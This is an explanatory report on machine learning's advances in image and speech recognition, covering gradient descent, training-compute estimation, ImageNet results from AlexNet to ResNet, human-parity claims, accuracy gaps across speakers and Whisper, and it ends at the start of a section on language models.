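# How machine learning advanced in images, speech, language and protein structure, and how its cost affects who controls advanced AI

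## What does it mean to train a machine learning system?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that builds programs from data. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, a programmer writes a general procedure with adjustable numbers in it, rather than rules about ears and whiskers. She then trains it by running a second procedure, which uses many examples to change the numbers until the answers are mostly right.

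Between about 2012 and 2022, machine learning transformed image recognition, speech recognition, language processing and the prediction of protein structures. The methods responsible were neural networks (programs made of layers of simple arithmetic units), trained on large datasets with fast chips. Over the same period, the cost of the largest systems rose from about a thousand dollars of graphics cards to sums that few organisations can raise. This report explains what advanced in those fields, why it became so expensive and who controls the result. The explanation is easier to follow with a few ideas about how training works and a unit for measuring how much training a developer has done.

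Before 2012, researchers did by hand much of what training does now. In computer vision they designed features, which are measurements computed from the pixels, such as where the edges and corners lie or which way the brightness changes around a distinctive point. A fairly simple learning method then sorted the images by those measurements, and only this step learned from data. Neural networks already existed, but through the 1990s and 2000s they did no better than rival methods, and few people in the field believed that a program could learn its own features from raw pixels. Opinion changed after AlexNet, a neural network, won an image recognition contest in 2012. Birchfield (2026) writes in *Introduction to Computer Vision* that by the time his earlier textbook was published in 2018, after twelve years of work, deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) had "eclipsed nearly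 all of the old methods".

### Loss and gradient descent

The smallest useful example has one parameter, which is the name for an adjustable number that training sets. Suppose a cyclist wants to predict how long a trip will take from its length. She has records of three trips: 1 km took 4 minutes, 2 km took 7, and 3 km took 8. Her model is

minutes = w × kilometres

and w is the parameter. To find a good w she needs a number that measures how bad any given w is. This number is the loss. A common choice is the average of the squared errors. If she starts with w = 1, the model predicts 1, 2 and 3 minutes, the errors are 3, 5 and 5, and the loss is (9 + 25 + 25) / 3, or about 19.7.

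She could try values of w at random, but gradient descent is quicker. It computes the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss changes as w increases, and then moves w in the direction that lowers it, by an amount proportional to the steepness. For these three trips the slope is (28/3) × (w − 3). At w = 1 that is about −18.7, so increasing w will lower the loss. If each move is 0.05 times the slope, w goes from 1 to 1.93, then 2.43, then 2.70, while the loss drops from 19.7 to 6.3, 2.5 and 1.4. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the slope is zero and the loss is 1. The loss never reaches zero because no single speed fits all three trips exactly.

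A step that is too large can make the loss rise. With 0.25 instead of 0.05, the first move overshoots to w = 5.67, the loss rises to 34, and each later move lands further from the minimum than the last.

The cyclist adds a second parameter, b, for the fixed number of minutes it takes to unlock the bicycle, so that minutes = w × kilometres + b. Gradient descent now computes two slopes, one for each parameter, and adjusts both parameters at once. The best values are w = 2 and b = 2.33, which reduce the loss to 0.22.

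Training a neural network uses the same procedure with a more flexible formula and far more parameters. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds the products, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as replacing a negative number with zero. It then passes the result to the next layer. Without the simple rule, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer.

To find the slopes, the training program first runs examples through the network and computes the loss (the forward pass). It then works back from the last layer to the first, computing a slope for every parameter (the backward pass). The program uses a batch of examples for each move instead of the whole dataset, because a batch gives a good enough estimate of the slope with a fraction of the work. For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained networks ranging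 from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. Their usual run made 250,000 moves, each on a batch of about 524,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Where the correct answers come from

The cyclist's records are labelled examples, because each input (a distance) comes with the right answer (a time). Many systems learn from examples like these, such as photographs labelled with the name of the object or recordings paired with transcripts. The drawback is that somebody has to label every example, even when there are a million photographs.

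The alternative is to hide part of the raw data and train the model to predict it. A language model gets the beginning of a text and has to predict the next token. Each token in the text serves in turn as the correct answer, so nobody has to label the data. The model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 10.8.

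Their text came from 20.3 million documents, taken from web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to, and contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. The selection still relied on some human judgement, because they kept only pages whose links had earned at least three points from other users. But choosing pages by such a rule is far cheaper than labelling them, which is much of the reason language models could grow so large. The two approaches also work well together, and a developer can train a model on raw data first and then on a smaller set of labelled examples.

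### Testing on data held back from training

A low loss on the training data is not enough. Suppose the cyclist adds a third parameter and fits a curve:

minutes = −(kilometres)² + 6 × kilometres − 1

It passes exactly through all three of her trips, so the loss is zero. But for a trip of 6 km it predicts minus one minute, while the two-parameter model, with its worse loss of 0.22, predicts a sensible 14 minutes. This failure is called overfitting, which means that a model reproduces the accidents of its examples but misses the pattern behind them. A network with a billion parameters has a large capacity to overfit.

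Researchers therefore hold some data back, train the model on the rest, and judge it by its loss on the held-back data. Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million tokens, about 3% of their dataset. They also tested on books and Wikipedia, which differ from the web pages in the training data. Loss on these texts was higher by a roughly constant amount, and models that did better on the held-back web pages also did better on the other texts. This is some evidence that test loss measures more than familiarity with one source.

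A benchmark applies the same idea across organisations. It is a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, such as the percentage of images named correctly, and it lets researchers compare systems built by different people in different years. The problems must stay out of the training data, because a system trained on the answers can score well for the same reason the cyclist's curve did. This is hard to guarantee when the problems are on the public web and developers train on much of it. Developers search the training data for copies of the problems and remove them, which they call decontamination.

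### Counting the arithmetic

After training, the parameters stay fixed, and running the finished model to produce outputs is called inference. Training happens once for each version of a model, while inference happens every time somebody uses it. Both consist almost entirely of multiplications and additions, so the same unit can measure both. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it.

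One way to estimate training compute starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

The third term accounts for the time chips spend idle while numbers arrive from memory or from other chips. It is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs, according to *Estimation*, a methods guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. *EngGPT2* (2026), the report on a smaller language model, gives a lower average of about 21% over 250,000 chip-hours, for a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP.

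The other way ignores the chips and counts operations. For most language models it comes down to a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the number of FLOP used per parameter per token in the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. In each layer, the backward pass calculates both the slopes for the layer's own parameters and the error signal passed to the previous layer, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains. Each takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP. If training goes through the same text twice, the tokens count twice.

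The two methods give the same estimate in a hypothetical example. A developer trains a model of 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, using 1,000 chips that each have a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The chips run at 40% of that peak for 35 days, or 3.02 million seconds, and so perform about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The model's size and data give the same total, since 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token × 2 × 10¹² tokens is 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth did one calculation a second, they would need nearly five million years to do that many.

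Inference takes less computing per token than training, because it needs only the forward pass. The models in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) write text and then train on it, so the study's formula includes both rates, 2 FLOP per parameter for each token generated and 6 for each token trained on. At these rates, training the invented model takes as much computing as generating 6 trillion tokens with it. A service with enough users will eventually generate that many, and Epoch AI cites an estimate from 2021 that inference already made up 70 to 90% of all computing for machine learning.

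For real models, the two methods agree less exactly, but still well enough. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open language model from Switzerland with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the developers' more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10²⁴. The main run took around 6 million chip-hours, which implies that each chip achieved a little under a third of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, a chip of the same generation. When Epoch AI applied both methods to a few models with the necessary details public, the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most. Epoch AI prefers counting operations where possible, because outsiders usually have to guess what share of peak speed the chips achieved.

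For some newer designs, the short formula should count only the parameters used for each token. Beam, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the company Reflection, has 501.3 billion parameters. Most are in 256 groups called experts, only a few of which are used for any one token. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 23.4 billion parameters are active at a time, and the main stage of training used 23.8 trillion tokens. Counting active parameters gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all of them would give a figure 21 times too high. The lower figure excludes a later four-week stage of training on practice tasks, which used about 10,500 chips.

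These conventions matter legally because some duties under the European Union's AI Act depend on a model's training compute. The European Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models (2025) set out both methods and accept estimates with an error of up to 30%. They also let providers leave out exploratory research and experiments whose results were thrown away. Epoch AI likewise advises against counting the trial versions that come before a final model, partly because developers seldom report them. So a model's training compute is normally less than the computing its developer paid for to build it.

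## How did computers learn to recognise images?

The contest that AlexNet won in 2012 took its photographs from ImageNet, a dataset the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began planning in 2006. Most researchers were then working on better methods, and Li wanted to give them more and better data. By 2010 her team had collected 14.2 million labelled images in 21,841 categories.

ImageNet took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. To find pictures, the ImageNet team sent the words for each category to several image search engines, but each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). To get more, the team added words from the dictionary definition (searching for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries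 into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

About 49,000 people in 167 countries then sorted through more than 160 million candidate images on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a set of images with a definition of a category and marked the images that matched it. Several workers voted on each image, and harder categories needed more votes. For example, five people might have to agree that an image showed a Burmese cat, but far fewer that it showed a cat.

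The yearly contest began in 2010 and used 1,000 of the categories. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million labelled images, and the organisers tested the systems on at least 100,000 more, whose labels they kept secret. An older contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 categories and 19,737 images in 2010. ImageNet's categories were also much more specific, and from 2012 they included 120 breeds of dog.

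Each image had only one label, even if it showed several things. A system shown a strawberry next to an apple could not know which one the label named, so the organisers allowed five guesses per image. Top-5 error is the percentage of test images for which none of the five guesses matches the label. Guessing at random gives 99.5%. The winners had error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, both using features that people had designed by hand.

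### How a convolutional layer works

AlexNet was a convolutional network, a kind of neural network suited to images. In an ordinary layer, each unit has its own parameter for every number in the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so each unit needs that many parameters. A unit that learns to detect an edge in the top left corner also can't detect the same edge in the bottom right.

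A convolutional layer uses a small grid of parameters, called a filter, and applies it at every position in the image. Here is a tiny grey image that is dark (0) on the left and bright (9) on the right, with a filter of nine parameters:

```
Image                  Filter         Output

0  0  0  9  9  9       -1  0  1       0  27  27  0
0  0  0  9  9  9       -1  0  1       0  27  27  0
0  0  0  9  9  9       -1  0  1
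0  0  0  9  9  9
```

The computer first places the filter over the top left three-by-three block of the image. It multiplies each parameter by the pixel underneath it and adds up the nine products to get the first number of the output. Every pixel in this block is 0, so the total is 0. The computer then moves the filter one pixel to the right. The filter's right-hand column now covers three 9s, and the total is 27. Moving one more pixel gives 27 again. At the last position in the row, both outer columns cover 9s, which cancel, so the total is 0. To get the second row of the output, the computer starts one pixel lower and repeats the process.

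The output is large where the image goes from dark to bright and zero where the brightness doesn't change, so this filter detects vertical edges. An edge from bright to dark would give −27, which the layer's simple rule turns into 0. Programmers used filters like this long before 2012 but chose the nine numbers themselves, whereas in a convolutional network gradient descent sets them.

A layer has many filters, and each produces its own grid of outputs. The first layer of AlexNet had 96 filters. The next layer applies its filters to those grids instead of the pixels, so it can detect combinations of edges, such as corners or textures. Later layers combine these in turn. Between some layers, a step called pooling shrinks the grids by keeping only the largest number in each small block, so the exact position of a feature matters less.

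Birchfield shows the benefit with a toy example. He trained two networks to tell a plus sign from a circle, using only shapes near the centre of the image, and tested them on shapes near the corners. An ordinary network got 73% right, while a convolutional one that also discarded position before its final decision got all of them right.

### AlexNet

Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever were graduate students at the University of Toronto, and Geoffrey Hinton was Krizhevsky's supervisor. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters, most of them in ordinary layers that came after five convolutional ones. Krizhevsky trained it in his bedroom at his parents' house on two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer graphics cards that cost $500 each at release. The network did not fit in one card's memory,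 so he split it between the two. Training went through the 1.2 million images 90 times and took five to six days.

These details are enough to estimate the training compute. A forward pass for one image took about 1.43 billion FLOP and the backward pass takes about twice as much, so 90 passes through the images come to roughly 4.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Apertus, the Swiss language model, took about 15 million times as much. The two cards could in theory have performed 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in five and a half days, so Krizhevsky got about 30% of their peak speed. The short formula for language models, applied here as 6 FLOP per parameter per image, gives a total about twelve times too low because a convolutional layer uses each parameter at many positions.

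The network had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million images, so overfitting was a serious risk. To reduce it, the team used random crops of each image and mirror images of those crops, which gave up to 2,048 versions of each image. They also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on another always being active.

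For the contest they averaged the predictions of seven networks. Networks trained separately make somewhat different mistakes, and averaging cancels some of them. Their top-5 error was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a team from the University of Tokyo.

Some tables give AlexNet's error as 16.4%, the team's best result using only the contest's own training images. Including two networks, out of seven, that had first trained on the whole of ImageNet, about 15 million images, brought the error down to 15.3%. The lower figure is usually quoted, but 16.4% is the fairer comparison with teams that used only the contest data, and it still leaves a lead of almost ten points. The 18.9% in the abstract by Krizhevsky and colleagues is the error on the 2010 contest data.

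AlexNet used a fairly old design. Yann LeCun had trained a smaller network of essentially the same kind to read handwritten digits in 1989, and another team's convolutional network, also trained on graphics cards, won four image competitions in 2011 and 2012. AlexNet was much larger than LeCun's network and was trained on far more data with faster chips. Its victory persuaded people largely because it suggested that a method they already knew had mostly lacked data and computing power.

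### Deeper networks

In 2013 the great majority of entrants used convolutional networks, and the error kept falling.

| Year | Winner | Main organisation | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | NEC Labs America | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | Xerox | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | University of Toronto | 16.4% (15.3% with extra data) |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Clarifai | 11.7% (11.2% with extra data) |
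| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Google | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Microsoft | 3.57% |

Much of the improvement came from adding layers. AlexNet had eight, and by 2014 the best networks had around twenty. But beyond a certain depth, more layers made the results worse. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained a small network with 14 layers and got a top-5 error of 13.3%. When they extended it to 30 layers, the error rose to 16.6%.

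This is odd, because the extra layers could in principle avoid doing harm by passing their input on unchanged. But gradient descent has difficulty finding parameters that make a stack of layers copy its input. Kaiming He and colleagues suggested that their way of adding depth might be wrong, or that the task might not be complex enough to need it. By the end of the year they had evidence for the first explanation.

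Their solution was the residual connection, which adds the input of a small group of layers back to its output. If x is the input and F(x) is what the layers compute from it, the group produces

output = x + F(x)

The layers now only have to make F(x) zero to copy the input. If the best output for an input of 5 is 5.2, they only have to learn the correction of 0.2.

The connection also helps the backward pass, which multiplies together the slopes of successive layers. If each slope is 0.25, the product over 30 layers is about 10⁻¹⁸, and the early layers hardly change during training. With a residual connection, each slope becomes 1 plus the slope of F, so the signal can travel back through the 1s without shrinking. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the 30-layer network still had a higher error after training than the 14-layer one, even though its starting parameters were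 chosen to stop the slopes from vanishing.

In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) used these connections to train networks, called ResNets, with up to 152 layers. An average of several ResNets won the 2015 contest with an error of 3.57%. In 2017 the winner reached 2.25%, and 29 of the 38 teams had an error below 5%. The organisers then ended the contest because it no longer posed a challenge.

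### Did machines become better than people at recognising images?

ResNet is often described as superhuman, because its error was below a human figure of 5.1%. Most of that claim rests on one person.

Russakovsky and colleagues built a web page that showed a test image beside the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. One annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, averaging about one a minute. He got 5.1% wrong, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. Another annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and got about 12% wrong. He made almost half of these errors because he had not noticed that the right category was on the list.

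So the human error rate depends heavily on how much practice people have had, and also on how many people take part. On 204 images that both annotators labelled, they were both wrong on 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%. That sample is very small, but it suggests that people can do better than 5.1%.

Earlier in 2015, before ResNet, He and colleagues had reported 4.94%, also below 5.1%, with an average of six networks. The largest of these took three to four weeks to train on eight graphics cards. The difference from the human figure is too small to mean much, because with 1,500 images, chance alone can easily move the annotator's score by a percentage point in either direction. ResNet's lead over him is large enough to be real, but it was measured against only one annotator on one test.

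That test also favours machines in some ways. More than a third of the better annotator's errors were on fine distinctions, such as breeds of dog, which few people know and a network can learn from hundreds of labelled examples. GoogLeNet made more of its mistakes on things people find easy. About a fifth of its errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on the stem of a flower, which caused none of the annotator's errors. It also had trouble with photo filters, drawings and plush toys.

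He and colleagues wrote that their result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general. They said that machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects, and that their own network failed on pictures that required understanding the context. It got 49% of letter openers and 38% of spotlights wrong. Naming one object was also the easiest of the contest's tasks. In 2014, the best system at finding every object from 200 categories in an image scored 43.9 out of 100 on a measure that penalises missed objects and false alarms.

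### New photographs and wrong labels

By the late 2010s, researchers had been tuning their systems to the same ImageNet images for years, so the systems may have become good at those images in particular. To check this, Recht and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) collected new test sets of 10,000 images each, following ImageNet's original procedure. A wide range of existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, counting only each model's first guess.

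However, the models that did best on the old images also did best on the new ones, which suggests that progress had not come from tuning to the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and that the models handled even this small change badly. The progress was therefore real, but the accuracy figures overstated how well the systems would do on other photographs.

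The labels were also less reliable than they first seemed. The contest's organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 wrong labels, or 0.3%. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) later estimated that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, a separate set of 50,000 images, were wrong. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of a wrong label, since many images show more than one object. Beyer and colleagues (2020) found that people choosing between the original label and a recent model's answer tended to prefer the model's.

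If a few per cent of the labels are wrong, an error rate of 2.25% is hard to interpret. The system gets five guesses per image, so it can sometimes include both the right answer and the official one. But a system with an error rate that low has probably also learned some of the labellers' habits, and a better score on the benchmark may not mean that it recognises objects better.

### The sale to Google

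Soon after the 2012 contest, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton formed a company called DNNresearch. They sold it to Google in 2013, along with AlexNet's source code. Google mainly gained the three researchers, since their method was already public and other groups were copying it within a year.

Yangqing Jia and Pierre Sermanet also moved from universities to Google. In the 2013 contest, Jia competed for the University of California, Berkeley, and Sermanet for New York University. A year later both were on the Google team that won with GoogLeNet. Companies had taken part from the start, and the winners of 2010 and 2011 came from the laboratories of NEC and Xerox. A university team won in 2012 with only two graphics cards, but the next three winners all came from companies.

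### Image understanding in 2026

Systems no longer have to choose from a fixed list of categories. As of 2026, general-purpose models can answer questions in ordinary language about a photograph, describe the scene, read the text in it or explain a chart. No single score measures performance on all these tasks the way top-5 error once did for ImageNet.

Their abilities are uneven. For example, Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2026) reported that the best model read analogue clocks correctly about 50% of the time, well below the rate for people. The task requires telling the hands apart, judging their angles and working out the time from them. Models released since then may do better.

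## How close did speech recognition come to human transcribers?

Neural networks changed speech recognition at about the same time as image recognition. In 2016 researchers at Microsoft announced that their system transcribed telephone conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. A team at IBM checked the claim the next year and disagreed, largely because the two companies had different figures for how many mistakes transcribers make.

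Both teams measured accuracy by word error rate. The scorer lines up a transcript with a trusted reference and counts the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and extra words (insertions):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

Suppose somebody says a sentence of six words, and the system gets three things wrong:

```
Spoken:       please  call  my  sister  after  -    lunch
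Transcribed:  please  call  -   sister  after  the  launch
```

It has dropped "my", added "the" and replaced "lunch" with "launch". That is three errors in six words, so the word error rate is 50%. The rate can go above 100% if a system adds enough words. The rate also counts every word equally, so leaving out "not" raises it as much as leaving out "um".

### From a pipeline to a single network

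Older systems had three main parts, which engineers built separately. An acoustic model took short slices of sound, typically 25 milliseconds long, and estimated which speech sounds they contained. A pronunciation dictionary listed the sounds that make up each word. A language model, trained on text, estimated how likely a sequence of words was. The system then looked for the words that gave the highest value of

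probability of the sound given the words × probability of the words

"She ate a pear" and "she eight a pair" sound the same, so the acoustic model cannot distinguish them. The recognizer chooses the first using a language model, which gives the second a very low probability because it is unlikely English.

Until the 2010s, the acoustic model was usually a hidden Markov model, which used statistics from transcribed recordings to calculate the probability of the next sound. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began to use neural networks for the acoustic model and kept the rest of the pipeline. One practical advantage was that the network could first learn from untranscribed recordings, which are much easier to get (McGuire, 2025, *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*). Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017), in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*,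 report that the error rate on Switchboard, a well-known collection of telephone calls, fell from 14% to 8.0%, then to 6.6%, and to 5.8% by 2016. They credit deep learning for the improvement, part of which came later from better networks and neural language models.

An end-to-end system replaces the pipeline with one network that turns sound into letters. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known early example, which came from the Chinese search company Baidu. Training such a network is difficult because a transcript doesn't show when the speaker said each letter. For every slice of sound, the network therefore outputs a probability for each letter and for a blank (written "-"). A fixed rule merges repeated letters and then removes the blanks, so "cc-aa-t" and "c-a-ttt" both spell "cat". Training raises the total probability of all sequences that spell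 the right transcript, so nobody has to mark where each letter starts.

The same design worked for Mandarin, with about 6,000 possible characters in place of the alphabet. Baidu's system needed no pronunciation dictionary or special handling of tones. As in older systems, a separate language model helped choose the final transcript.

This approach needed a lot of transcribed speech. Baidu used 11,940 hours of English, 8,600 of them from its own collections, and 9,400 hours of Mandarin. Ten times as much English data cut the error by about 40%. One training run took three to five days on 8 or 16 graphics cards, compared with three to six weeks on one.

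Amodei and colleagues compared Deep Speech 2 with workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Two people transcribed each clip, and only the better transcript counted. Deep Speech 2 still beat them on three of four sets of read speech. On clean recordings from audiobooks, for example, it got 5.3% of words wrong, compared with 5.8% for the workers. But on sentences that people read aloud in buses, cafés and streets, it got 21.8% wrong, almost twice the workers' 11.8%. It was also clearly worse than the workers on three of four groups of accents.

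### Microsoft's claim and IBM's reply

Conversation is harder to transcribe than speech read aloud from a text, because people interrupt themselves, mumble and refer to things only the two of them know about. Microsoft used a two-part test from 2000. Strangers discuss an assigned topic in the Switchboard part, and friends and relatives talk about whatever they like in the CallHome part.

Researchers often quoted a human error rate of 4% for this kind of speech. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) looked for the source of that figure and found only a reference to a "personal communication", so they measured the rate themselves in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*. Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the team included the test calls without saying so. One person transcribed each recording from scratch, and a second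 listened and corrected the transcript. The measured rate therefore reflected professionals' ordinary work.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's system combined many acoustic networks with neural language models rather than being end-to-end. Some of the acoustic networks used convolutions and residual connections, as in image recognition. Better language models alone reduced the Switchboard error of one acoustic network from 8.6% to 6.6%. On Switchboard, the final system made about 20 fewer word errors than the human transcribers in 21,000 words. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), two members of the Microsoft team, report in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* that this difference was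 not statistically significant. The result therefore supports the claim that the system matched these transcribers, but not that it surpassed them.

IBM's transcribers worked under better conditions. Their employer knew about the experiment, chose them for their past work and taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts. Three people transcribed the calls independently, and a fourth checked each version. Saon and colleagues used the best of the three as the human benchmark. Their system was more accurate than Microsoft's, but they concluded that it had not reached human parity.

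Choosing the best person by their score on the test favours the humans. On Switchboard, IBM's system did slightly better than one of the three transcribers, who had an error rate of 5.6% after checking. But on CallHome, even the least accurate of the three had an error rate of 7.8%, well below the system's 10.3%.

A likely reason the two human scores on CallHome differ so much is that IBM's transcribers could listen to the whole conversation, while Microsoft's heard separate snippets of only one side of the call, as Microsoft's system did. Microsoft's transcribers also left out many more words. They missed "I" 73 times in the CallHome recordings, while the best IBM transcriber missed it 20 times.

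Microsoft's comparison was fair in that people and the machine got the same audio, but it removed context that people are good at using. Under those conditions the system matched an ordinary commercial transcription service, but not careful people who had more time and the full conversation. A claim of human parity means little without details of who the people were, how long they had and what they could hear.

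IBM's team also pointed out that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training data. Stolcke and Droppo checked whether this had helped their system. Its error rate was 5.9% for the familiar speakers and 7.5% for the four new ones. The human transcribers showed almost the same difference, at 6.0% and 7.7%, so the new speakers were probably harder to understand. But with only four new speakers, the check could easily miss a small advantage.

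The mistakes were also similar. People and machine both had trouble with short words such as "a", "and" and "it", and the same speakers tended to be difficult for both. The main exception was that Microsoft's system often wrote "uh-huh" when the speaker had said "uh". The two sound alike, but people say "uh" to make the listener wait and "uh-huh" to let the other person carry on. At a speech technology conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one a person had written. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is close to guessing.

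Scores on this test also depend on the reference transcripts and the scoring rules. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) hired a linguist to correct the references and changed the rules for contractions and for words like "uh-huh". The error rate of a newer IBM research system fell from a published 4.3% to 2.3%, although the system had not changed. The best of four paid human transcription services had an error rate of 4.3% under the new rules. By 2022, a machine had beaten professional services on Switchboard, but its developers had tuned it on the test set, and most of the test speakers were also in its training data.

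### Unequal accuracy across speakers

An average error rate can also hide large differences between speakers. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, 2020) tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They matched the recordings by the speakers' age and gender. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, but its error rates of 27% and 15% were still far above the 5.8% that the company's research system had achieved on Switchboard.

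The consequences were worse than the averages suggest. If a transcript is useless when more than half its words are wrong, 23% of the clips from Black speakers produced useless transcripts, compared with 1.6% of those from white speakers. In *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found that recognition failures made African American users feel othered.

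Koenecke and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap in each part of the systems. Vocabulary could not explain it, because the systems' vocabularies included at least 98% of the words that either group used. Grammar did not seem to explain it either. The companies' language models were secret, but three public ones predicted Black speakers' words slightly better than white speakers' overall. The team then compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in the same words. The error rates for Black speakers were still about twice as high on average. This suggests that the gap came from the acoustic models, probably because the training data had too few recordings of Black speakers.

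All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so some of the gap may reflect region. But the systems made more errors on speakers who used more features of African American Vernacular English. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used few of these features, the typical error rate was close to that of the white speakers in California.

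### Whisper and web-scale data

If the problem is a lack of varied recordings, the web is an obvious source. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, a system built at OpenAI, where Ilya Sutskever of the AlexNet team then worked. OpenAI collected 680,000 hours of audio that already had transcripts online. That is about 78 years of sound, and 57 times the English data behind Deep Speech 2.

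Nobody checked all these transcripts by hand. Some came from other speech recognition systems, so the team wrote filters to remove text that showed signs of this, such as having no commas or being entirely in capitals. Mistakes still got through. Most of the 9,000 hours labeled as Welsh speech with English translations was English speech that the software had mistaken for Welsh.

The benefits of the data's variety outweighed the harm from its imperfections. Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with a model trained on LibriSpeech, the audiobook recordings on which Deep Speech 2 had narrowly beaten people. Both models had an error rate of 2.7% on clean LibriSpeech recordings. On other collections, including meetings, telephone calls and noisy rooms, Whisper averaged 12.8% and the other model 29.3%. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes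 that large and varied data can substitute for carefully prepared transcripts.

A system can beat people on a benchmark and then do badly elsewhere because most systems have trained on hundreds of hours of speech from the same source as the test, while a person usually takes it without preparation. Whisper had not trained on the test collections' own training data, so its scores are fairer to compare with people's. On 25 recordings that ranged from broadcasts to phone calls, four human transcription services were a fraction of a percentage point more accurate than Whisper. A fifth, whose transcribers had help from software, was 1.15 points more accurate. These results put Whisper close to human accuracy, although 25 recordings are a small sample.

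Whisper also had an error rate of 16.2% on the collection from which Koenecke and colleagues drew their Black speakers, less than half that of the model trained on LibriSpeech. This does not show whether the racial gap had narrowed, because the test used different clips and scoring rules from their study and included no matching group of white speakers.

Results for non-native speakers are encouraging. McGuire tested five recent systems on English speakers whose first languages were Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. Whisper did best on read sentences, with about 5.4% errors, and RevAI did best when the speakers told a story, with 6.3%. McGuire's measure is slightly gentler than word error rate because it adds insertions to the number of words it divides by. The recordings came from only 24 people in a laboratory, so they are weak evidence of how well the systems would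 handle accented speech in a noisy street.

The differences between languages in 2022 were much larger. Only 117,000 of Whisper's 680,000 hours of training data were transcribed speech in languages other than English, and those hours were spread over 96 languages. Radford and colleagues found that a language's error rate halved for roughly every sixteenfold increase in its training data. At that rate, a language with 100 hours of transcribed speech would need 25,600 hours to cut its error rate to a quarter. Whisper made more errors in Hebrew, Telugu, Chinese and Korean than this pattern predicts, perhaps because they share little with the European languages that dominated the data.

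## How did language models come to handle many tasks?

A speech recogniser uses its language model only to choose the most likely of several transcripts. By 2020 a large language model could translate, answer quiz questions and do simple sums, although nobody had trained it specifically for any of these tasks. The design that made this possible came from machine translation.

### Neural translation and attention

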